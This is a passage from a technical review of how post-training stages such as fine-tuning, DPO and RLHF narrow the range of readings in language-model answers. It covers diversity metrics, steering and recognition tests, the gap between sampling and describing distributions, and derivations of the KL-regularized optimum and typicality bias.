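| Short news summaries (XSum) | 80 | 6 | 37 | 44 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 60 | 8 | 9 | 63 |

Much of the instruct line's loss from preference tuning came from summaries and tasks with checkable answers. On the value-laden PRISM prompts, fine-tuning caused most of the loss in both lines, though preference tuning removed about a third of the diversity that remained in the instruct line. Both lines finished with 22% of the base model's diversity on these prompts. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers, fell from 4.6 to 1.6.

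DPO doesn't always narrow a model's range. On grade-school mathematics, it recovered 21% of the base diversity in the instruct line, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. Which stage removes the most diversity can also change with a model's size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* found that fine-tuning caused a larger loss than DPO in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but a smaller one in the 13-billion-parameter version.

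### Why wording grew more varied

On PRISM, the vocabulary score rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the final reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. The vocabulary score counts distinct word sequences across all 16 answers, adjusted for length, so an answer that keeps repeating itself lowers the score. Base models are prone to this kind of repetition at low temperatures. Embedding distance compares whole answers with each other. Sixteen fluent essays about the brother's heart medication could score high on vocabulary and low on distance if they used varied wording but all recommended telling his wife.

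Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. The base model's vocabulary score on PRISM rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at its recommended setting, so the study's low temperature explains some of the gap but not most of it. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to write long, polished answers, in which the same point can be phrased many ways.

The entailment measure can detect opposing claims that embeddings miss. In this study it is 0 if all the answers entail each other, 1 if they are neutral on average, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh entailments. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the final reasoning model 1.04 and the final instruct model 0.95. The reasoning model's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, possibly because they were incoherent. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the instruct line's lower score as a loss of different stances.

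Both conclusions depend on small differences in a measure that suits short answers better. The classifier handles single sentences, so the measure compares the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. Two essays that make the same argument in a different order would produce mostly unrelated pairs and a score near 1. On grade-school mathematics, where answers are short and follow similar steps, the score fell from 1.08 in the base model to 0.70 in the reasoning line. PRISM answers averaged about 720 words across the models, and at that length a score near 1 is weak evidence about stance.

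### Switching off visible reasoning

Written reasoning might cause the narrowing if it leads every sample to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the reasoning models an empty reasoning section, so they answered immediately. On PRISM, embedding distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. Training had apparently changed which answers were likely, and the model gave much the same ones without written reasoning.

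The paper reports no recovery of diversity on any task, but its own figures for summaries don't fit that claim. Without reasoning, the embedding distance between summaries of the same Reddit post doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. However, the share of summaries that a model judge preferred to human-written ones fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the new variety may have been error. The paper also notes that the models were not trained to answer without reasoning. The experiment tests only one change of format, so users might still get a different view by asking for one.

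### Are the missing answers worth having?

Lake and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation. They argue that most of the apparent loss comes from quality control and from merging several views into one longer answer. As evidence of merging, they collected five answers to each controversial question and used GPT-4 to sort them by stance. The Llama 2 base model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side. The chat model's answers averaged 412 words and mostly presented both sides, and its stance was much more consistent across samples.

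For example, suppose a base model is asked about the brother's secret. Some answers recommend telling his wife, others recommend pressing him to tell her, a few recommend keeping the secret, and one recommends speaking to his doctor. After training, every answer discusses the first three options. The answers no longer differ in which options they cover, but each now covers three of the four instead of one. A user who asks once is better off, even though no answer mentions the doctor any more.

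Lake and colleagues found that base answers with missing content were usually low quality, but GPT-4 rated the whole answer and not the missing idea, so this doesn't show that the omissions are harmless. A clumsy 37-word reply that sensibly suggests the doctor could get a low rating and count as no loss. Lake and colleagues also warn against assuming that aligned models will handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings. They compared only the base model with the finished one, so we can't tell from their results which training stage caused the change.

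Karouzos and colleagues respond with their comparison of all answers and correct answers on six checkable tasks. These are the results for the base model and the final instruct model:

| Task | Distance among all answers | Distance among correct answers | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
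| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programs from a description (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. The paper's text gives different shares for some tasks, such as 38% for MBPP, but it also ranks formatting instructions highest and HumanEval lowest. HumanEval ranks lowest because the base model's programs seldom worked. The comparison is biased because it leaves out prompts with fewer than two correct answers, so the base model's figures come only from prompts it could solve, which tend to be easier.

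Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides are partly right, which is convincing for tasks with checkable answers. But PRISM has no answer key, so the study has no equivalent split for it. A model judge preferred the final instruct model's PRISM answers to the base model's 91% of the time. This confirms that quality rose but doesn't show whether any of the lost answers were defensible.

The split also leaves the other half of Lake and colleagues' explanation untested. A model can merge several views into one answer on PRISM, but not on a maths problem, which has only one answer. Sixteen long PRISM answers that all describe the same range of opinions would have similar embeddings, so the study would record a collapse even if coverage had improved. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't identify which perspectives disappeared. Testing the explanation would require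 measuring coverage on PRISM at every checkpoint, both within each answer and across all sixteen.

### Is "preference tuning" the right name for the cause?

Preference tuning narrows the range of interpretations, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF narrowed summaries beyond supervised fine-tuning, and in Olmo 3's instruct line DPO removed more than a third of the remaining diversity. But on value-laden questions, most of the loss in both of the main Olmo 3 lines came earlier, at a stage that involves no comparisons between answers. "Post-training" describes the cause more accurately, but it is still too broad, because one round of Olmo 3's fine-tuning increased variety.

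Preference tuning may also narrow a model's range indirectly, through its fine-tuning data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples came largely from other assistants, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If those assistants gave a narrow range of answers, a model that copied them would become narrow before its own preference tuning began. The same possibility made it harder to explain text-davinci-002's narrow range in 2022. A stage-by-stage comparison can't detect this indirect effect, because it shows when a model changed but not why its training examples were alike.

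An experiment could separate these causes by fine-tuning copies of one base model on three sets of answers to the same prompts, one written by many people, one by many assistants and one by a single assistant. Half of the copies would then receive identical preference tuning. If the copies trained on human answers stayed broad until preference tuning, it would be fair to name the loss after that stage. If the copies trained on a single assistant's answers were already narrow before preference tuning, developers would need to change the fine-tuning data first. The human answers would also show how much variety to expect.

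## Checking whether missing readings can still be elicited

A reading that never appears in a model's ordinary answers may be suppressed, in which case the model can still produce it and a better prompt may bring it back, or lost, in which case prompts won't work well and developers have to train the model again. Repeated sampling of ordinary answers can't distinguish the two cases, because the count is zero in both. In the example of the brother's heart medication, the tuned model by default never recommended keeping the secret or speaking to his doctor, but on request it argued for keeping the secret far more reliably than for speaking to the doctor.

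A tester can learn more with three checks. The first is to ask the model to adopt the reading, for example by answering as someone who puts confidentiality first. The second is to ask it to recognise the reading, by picking which of two answers puts confidentiality first. The third is to ask it how readings are distributed, such as what share of people would keep the secret. A model can pass one check and fail another, and the pattern of failures helps to show what went wrong.

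### Training models toward one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately trained models toward one side of a disagreement and tested whether they could still take and recognise the other side. They used questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. Each question offers two reasonable actions at opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. For example, a travel question pairs fixing the schedule in advance with deciding along the way, which sets predictability against tolerance of uncertainty.

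The researchers trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of each dimension, which made twelve copies. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They tested the models on all the questions about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics, none of which were in the training data.

The scoring was strict. A model "follows both sides" on a question only if it picks the matching action when told to favour one side and also when told to favour the other. The same rule applies to recognition. A model that guesses at random would score about 25%, and one that always picks the same action would score 0%. These are the averages for Llama 3.1, including a later repair that the researchers call recognition tuning:

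| Measure | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first figure is 50% because the average includes copies trained toward both ends. The default changed before the copies stopped following both sides. They still followed both on 27% of questions after 48 training updates, but on almost none after further training. The results were nearly the same for work and family, so the copies had learned a general preference and not just the answers to particular questions.

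The DPO results show most clearly that a model can favour one side by default and still follow instructions to take the other. GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time at every strength of the KL penalty, λ. But with λ at 2, it still followed and recognised both sides on more than 80% of questions, while with λ at 0.05 both scores fell below 25%. Testing only the default answers would have made these models look equally narrow.

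With RLHF, the default depended much more on the penalty, and the copies chose the trained side 52% of the time with λ at 0.2 and 92% with λ at 0.001. Their ability to follow and recognise both sides declined during training at every setting, and faster when λ was smaller. The researchers also reversed some of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among raters. At the smallest λ, reversing a quarter of the labels barely changed the default (93%), while reversing 45% lowered it to 70%.

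Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the loss. Dierking and colleagues also had the fine-tuned Llama copies answer in their own words, and a model judge scored the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side. When asked for the side opposed to their training, the copies averaged 5.12, compared with 6.28 before training. They almost never picked the opposing action from a list, but their written answers still supported it on average. A model might never select "keep the secret" but still write a passable argument for it, so failing a multiple-choice test doesn't by itself show that a reading is lost.

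### Repairing recognition

A model that fails to follow a requested side may be unable to identify which answer fits the request, or it may be able to identify that answer but still give its usual one. In these experiments, most failures to follow a side occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognise it. Dierking and colleagues then trained the narrowed Llama copies only on recognition, showing them a principle and two actions and rewarding them for choosing the action that matched, for both sides. The training never required a model to adopt a side. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, again including work and family questions.

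Ten of the twelve copies still chose the side favored by the earlier training by default on at least 92% of questions, but in the other two this fell to 74% and 35%. Written answers also recovered, averaging 6.63 for the requested side. However, 13% of them were malformed and did not count, and in one copy 79% were malformed.

The speed of the recovery supports the view that the model had retained the missing side and only needed help identifying it. However, the recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other. The model also does not need to recognise a side to follow it. Before any training, Llama followed both sides on 88% of questions but recognised both on only 76%, so on at least 12% of questions it followed both sides without recognising both.

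A second experiment used political questions from Pew Research Center surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans held opposing majority views. Fine-tuning toward one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition tuning then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%, both well above their original levels. It must therefore have taught the model something new on these questions, and part of the recovery on the cultural questions may also be new learning. Whether the gains are recovered or newly learned matters for deciding what the original training destroyed, though it may not matter to a developer who wants a steerable model.

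The training was also far more one-sided than ordinary post-training, which mixes many tasks and values and uses examples that don't all favour one end of a scale. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant when the experiment began, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. The study shows that training a model toward one side can damage access to the other, but it doesn't measure how much access released models have lost.

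The test format was also a problem, because the Llama copies had learned to answer in whole sentences but had to choose a letter, and some gave little probability to either letter. This mismatch doesn't explain the fine-tuning result, since steerability was at most 0.9% in the six copies that still gave the letters at least 80% of their probability. The RLHF scores are less certain, because most of the RLHF copies gave the letters less than 40%.

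### Steering released models

Sorensen and colleagues tested how ordinary post-training affects a model's ability to be steered by examples, often one person's earlier answers. They used Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks, to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Across 76 comparisons with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35, significantly raised it in 7 and made no significant difference in 33, which leaves one comparison unaccounted for. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning teaches.

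On eight tests of general ability, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the models had not simply become worse at learning from examples. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give a model priors too strong for a few examples to override, or focus it too much on tasks with one right answer.

Tuning also harms the models' probability estimates more than their best guesses. When Gemma 3 predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the typical probability it gave to a person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model gave almost no probability to the answers it didn't choose, so it will seldom produce them even when asked many times, and even when it can partly predict who would give them.

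Predicting a stranger from a few answers is harder than arguing for a position the user names, so these results probably understate how well the models would follow a plain request. The models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, found that newer and larger models shift their political answers more reliably than older and smaller models. They tested models from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to GPT-5 mini on yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom.

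The models' answers depended heavily on the form of the request. In most models, including GPT-4.1, a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to advise from the left or the right changed few answers. Adding a description of that side's position on nine topics helped little. Four worked examples in the user's message, each answering a political question from one side, produced much larger shifts, especially on economic questions. A tester who tried only the system prompt would have concluded that many of these models couldn't change sides.

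But the shifts may partly be due to how the questions were worded. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions so that "yes" meant the less liberal position, most models moved in unexpected directions. A steering test should therefore include both versions of a question. The study didn't test base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training made steering easier or harder.

A missing position can also appear without anyone requesting it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that replacing a contested term with the other side's term reversed the position a model supported in 16.9% of matched comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed models. This suggests that some positions are absent only under one wording. But this sensitivity to wording is a poor substitute for steerability, because a user who uses one side's vocabulary may not want that side's answer.

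### Describing a range without sampling from it

A model may be able to state how often each answer should appear but not produce answers at those rates. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. In 2022, janus found the same kind of narrowness in text-davinci-002, though the most common answer was a different number.

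Giving the model explicit frequencies didn't help. When asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B in all 200. It evidently used the percentages, but only to choose a single answer. Raising the temperature can't fix this. The model made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B, so producing a 70:30 ratio would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

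Reasoning step by step also failed. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if it was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote down were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule gave A every time.

GPT-4o could describe the requested distributions almost exactly, even though its repeated answers didn't follow them. Over five tasks, those answers had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target, so about half of them would have had to change to match it. When GPT-4o wrote out a list of 20 answers or a set of probabilities in one reply, the distance was 0.03. It was composing a list with the right proportions rather than drawing the 20 answers at random, since it wrote them in nearly the same order each time.

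The prompt had already stated the proportions and the model only needed to repeat them, which makes this contrast less impressive. A better test is whether the model can describe a distribution it hasn't been given. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from those of the real respondents. When the researchers instead asked for the share of people who would give each answer, the distance fell to 0.22. Matching the simulated people to the actual respondents didn't close the gap. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were more accurate than its simulations (0.34 compared with 0.49).

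When Jang and colleagues asked the simulated people some of the questions 50 times, 57% of the person-question pairs produced the same answer every time. This consistency is a problem because each simulated person stands for everyone with the same six characteristics, and those people disagree with each other. It would not be a fault if each simulated person stood for one individual, since a real person asked twice would often repeat an answer too.

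A distance of 0.22 is still a large error. GPT-4o may also have learned about American opinion from published surveys, so its descriptions could be much worse for a group that pollsters rarely reach. In the example of the brother's secret, a model's estimate that 20% of people favour secrecy would show that the view can still be elicited, but would be weak evidence about the true percentage.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models show the same gap to varying degrees. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls and its favourite, 73, only 11% of the time. Both could still write lists with the requested proportions. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, compared sampled and described distributions in more recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One set of tasks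 used economic games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give a stranger. The measure was how far the model's choices would have to move to match people's:

| Model | Sampled choices | Described choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur 70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Centaur is the exception because its developers trained it on records of human behaviour. It samples people's choices better than the general-purpose models do but describes them much worse. The gap between describing and sampling therefore depends on what a model was trained to do, and a model that describes choices well won't necessarily sample them well.

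### Which training stages widen the gap

To find out whether post-training causes the sampling failure, Jang and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on five tasks with stated frequencies. Tuning increased the average distance from the target from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were not reliable samplers either. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so the problem doesn't require preference tuning. Llama could still describe a distribution after tuning, and it was the only family where the researchers tested this ability in both versions. Both wrote accurate lists, and the tuned model's were slightly more precise.

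Across the OLMo 2 checkpoints, the error, measured as average distance, rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DPO, the preference-tuning stage, thus added about as much error as supervised fine-tuning. In the later Olmo 3, by contrast, fine-tuning caused most of the loss on value-laden questions. The studies measured different things, though, and a model's failure to imitate a weighted coin may not predict how it handles a moral dilemma. The OLMo 2 stages are also cumulative, so the figures don't isolate the effect of DPO.

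Additional training doesn't always cause this damage. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on text other than instructions, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 in the same comparison.

The base and tuned models had also received different prompts, because base models need worked examples. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the change that tuning had made. They then added a fraction α of this change back to the base model:

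weights = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

At α = 0 this gives the base model, at 1 the tuned model, and at 1.25 a model pushed further in the same direction. The results were:

| α | OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5, full instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
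| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error rose with the size of the weight change, apart from a negligible dip at the first step for OLMo 2. The models also became more certain. The average probability of Qwen's most likely answer rose from 0.59 in the base model to 0.85 at α = 1 and 0.95 at α = 1.25. This is good evidence that the weight change causes the failure, at least in these models of 7 billion parameters. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, since the OLMo 2 series stops before DPO and the Qwen change combines several stages. It's also unclear whether a smaller α would be a practical remedy, because the researchers didn't test how well the intermediate models followed instructions in general.

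### Choosing a remedy from the three checks

Used together, the checks suggest what to try first when a defensible reading is missing from a model's ordinary answers:

| Takes the reading when asked | Recognises it | Includes it when describing people's views | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask for several readings, or change the default |
| No | Yes | Yes | Change the form of the request, for example by adding worked examples |
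| No | No | Yes | Recognition tuning |
| No | No | No | State the reading in the prompt, or add training data that contains it |

If a model can still produce a missing reading, a change of prompt can bring it out. Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, which relies on its ability to describe alternative readings. Varying the wording of a prompt across calls can also bring out other answers. To make these readings appear without special prompting, developers can use training methods such as Spectrum Tuning or stance-distribution matching, which aim to change how often each answer appears.

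If the model rarely argues for speaking to the brother's doctor, but can pick out that advice from a pair of answers and estimates that 10% of people would give it, the developer should try other prompts before retraining. If the model confuses the advice with pressing the brother to tell his wife, more prompting is unlikely to help, and training it to tell the two apart is a better first step.

These are working guesses, because none of the studies applied all three checks to the same model and questions. The evidence for recognition tuning is the most limited, since it comes from one older model, Llama 3.1, that the researchers had deliberately narrowed. The gap between describing and sampling has better support, because it also appears in 2026 models. The steering losses in Spectrum Suite may be smaller in current models if the trend in *Political Plasticity* has continued.

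Asking a model to take or recognise a reading can't reveal one that the tester has overlooked, because the tester has to name the reading first. An open request to describe what people would advise, and why, might elicit the doctor option even if the tester had never thought of it.

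## Why preference tuning favours the most common reading

Preference tuning can lead a model to give one reading almost every time, even when only slightly more than half of raters prefer it. The usual training objective favours this result even if the reward model captures the raters' choices perfectly. Other causes, such as raters' taste for familiar text and too little variety in the fine-tuning examples, can also narrow a model's readings, and they call for different remedies.

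### The optimum of the usual objective

For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y before preference tuning, p(y) its probability afterwards and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximize

Σ p(y) r(y) − λ Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the tuned and the starting model, and λ times this sum is the KL penalty. To find the maximum, consider the candidate

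p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes p₀ cancel and leaves

λ ln Z − λ Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore p*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/λ). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give a similar proof and credit the result to the paper that introduced DPO, a method with the same optimum.

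For any two answers A and B, Z cancels:

p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

A fixed difference in reward therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which grows exponentially as λ shrinks. Only the ratio of reward to λ matters, so two developers' values of λ are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Reward models usually get their scale from the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of choices between two options that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

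P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal rewards give 50%. In reverse, if a share P of raters prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(P/(1 − P)).

Suppose raters compare two answers about the brother's heart medication, A ("tell his wife") and B ("press him to tell her"), and 55% prefer A. The difference in reward is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the tuned odds of A against B are exp(0.20/λ). At λ = 0.1 they are 7.4 to 1, so the model gives A 88% of the time. At λ = 0.05 they are 55 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. The same calculation for other majorities gives:

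| Raters who prefer A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers. An answer's probability after tuning is proportional to its starting probability times s^(1/λ), where s is the share of raters who prefer it. They report that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

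Actual training often stops well short of this optimum. Dierking and colleagues reversed 45% of the labels in one test, which amounts to a 55% majority, with λ = 0.001. The formula gives practically 100% for the default, but the actual figure was 70%. Kirk and colleagues' summaries became less varied as λ rose, which the formula doesn't explain. The formula describes the target of training but is a poor guide to how close a particular run will get to it.

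Exaggerating a majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If 80% of raters pick the grammatical sentence, a model that writes it 99.9999% of the time is better than one that writes it only 80% of the time. Disagreement about the brother's secret is more likely to reflect people's values, but the objective treats both kinds the same.

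### When the starting model outweighs the raters

The most common reading among raters may not be the most common one in the starting model. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "tell his wife" 90% of the time and "press him to tell her" 10% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer the second answer. After preference tuning at λ = 1, the odds of the first answer are 9 × (40/60), or 6 to 1, so the model still gives it 86% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the model gives the second answer 86% of the time. The two answers are equally likely only when λ is about 0.18, and this value differs between prompts, so a developer can't choose one λ that keeps both readings common on every prompt.

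Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the tuned model almost never reflects minority preferences. A small λ can cause this. At λ = 0.1, if the starting model gives two answers equal probability, any preference above 70% in the reward model becomes a probability above 99% in the tuned model. The starting model can also cause collapse, because no reward can raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero.

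Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt with two starting models, Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, although the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suggest that differences in length may explain this gap, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to shrink with every token added.

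If so, we can infer little about readings from the result. A long answer that recommends telling the wife is far less probable than a short one with the same advice, but both express the same reading. The probability of a reading is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it, so readings can be equally probable even when individual answers are not.

### What "mode-seeking" gets wrong

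A common explanation for narrowing is the direction of the KL penalty. KL divergence isn't symmetric. *Reverse* KL, the usual choice, averages over the tuned model's answers, while *forward* KL averages over the answers of the model or target that the tuned model is compared with. When a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, minimizing forward KL stretches the curve over both, while minimizing reverse KL places it over one, because reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability in the gap between them. Researchers such as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in a paper on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks, therefore describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking".

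*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) argues that intuitions about KL from fitting a single bell curve don't carry over to language models. A bell curve has only one peak, but a language model can divide its probability among any number of answers. With enough training, minimizing KL in either direction would bring such a model to its target. The diversity of its answers then depends on whether the target, p*, has more than one peak, which the paper defines as giving high probability to every high-reward answer.

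Two common situations prevent this. In the first, rewards differ slightly and λ is small. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at λ = 0.001 the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In the second, the rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers on most checkable tasks. The exponential factor is then 1, so an answer that starts 20 times rarer than another stays 20 times rarer, whatever the value of λ.

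Switching the penalty to forward KL changes the target to

p(y) = λ p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This target can also have one peak or several, depending on λ, so changing the direction doesn't guarantee a wider range.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula for reverse KL in a simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other a reward of 1.0 but was less likely at the start. The formula predicted that the favoured answer would switch at λ = 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

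Their test on a language model is harder to reconcile with the formula. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Under the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so the optimum doesn't explain why one answer disappeared, especially in the runs that settled on 2.

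Chance during training probably contributed. Suppose a model starts with a 60% chance of answering 1 and a 40% chance of answering 2, then drifts to answering 1 every time. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for this drift in the objective is only 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so it would do little to reverse the drift.

Ordinary requests showed much less narrowing. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a reward model on real chat requests, the average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another. Both changes are smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. Training can therefore cause little measurable loss of diversity even when the optimum is very narrow, at least in a short training run.

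Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second view. Xiao and colleagues show that without the penalty, even a 51% majority for one answer makes the optimum exclude the other completely.

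Slocum and colleagues still have a point that the penalty uses one coefficient, λ, both to spread the answers out and to keep them close to the starting model. A developer who raises λ to protect minority readings also preserves more of the starting model's errors, which is why several altered objectives separate the two effects.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

A reading can gain an advantage even if raters have no preference for it on its merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters systematically favour text that feels familiar, which they call *typicality bias*. They base this on psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They measure familiarity by the probability a base model assigns to the text, and write the reward as

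r(y) = true quality of y + α ln p₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Here p₀ serves both as the measure of familiarity and as the starting model. Putting this reward into the optimum gives, for answers of equal true quality,

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/λ)

Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, so tuning shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones, much as lowering the temperature does. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the power is 3. If each of the four verdicts on the brother's secret corresponds to one answer, the starting split of 50, 30, 15 and 5% becomes about 80, 17, 2 and 0.1%. The effective number of readings falls from 3.13 to 1.77, although the raters consider all four verdicts equally good.

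Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In four other preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more predictable one 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 made the choices in one of those datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

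There is good evidence for the bias, but not for a power near 3. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the estimates use the average log-probability per token. For a 200-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.57/200 on the whole-answer log-probability. At λ = 0.1, the power is then 1.03, and the four shares become about 51, 30, 15 and 5%. For a single-token answer, the power would be 6.7. If the formula holds, the measured bias could strongly narrow one-word verdicts but would barely affect long essays.

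The estimate may also reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable, in which case raters have good reason to choose it.

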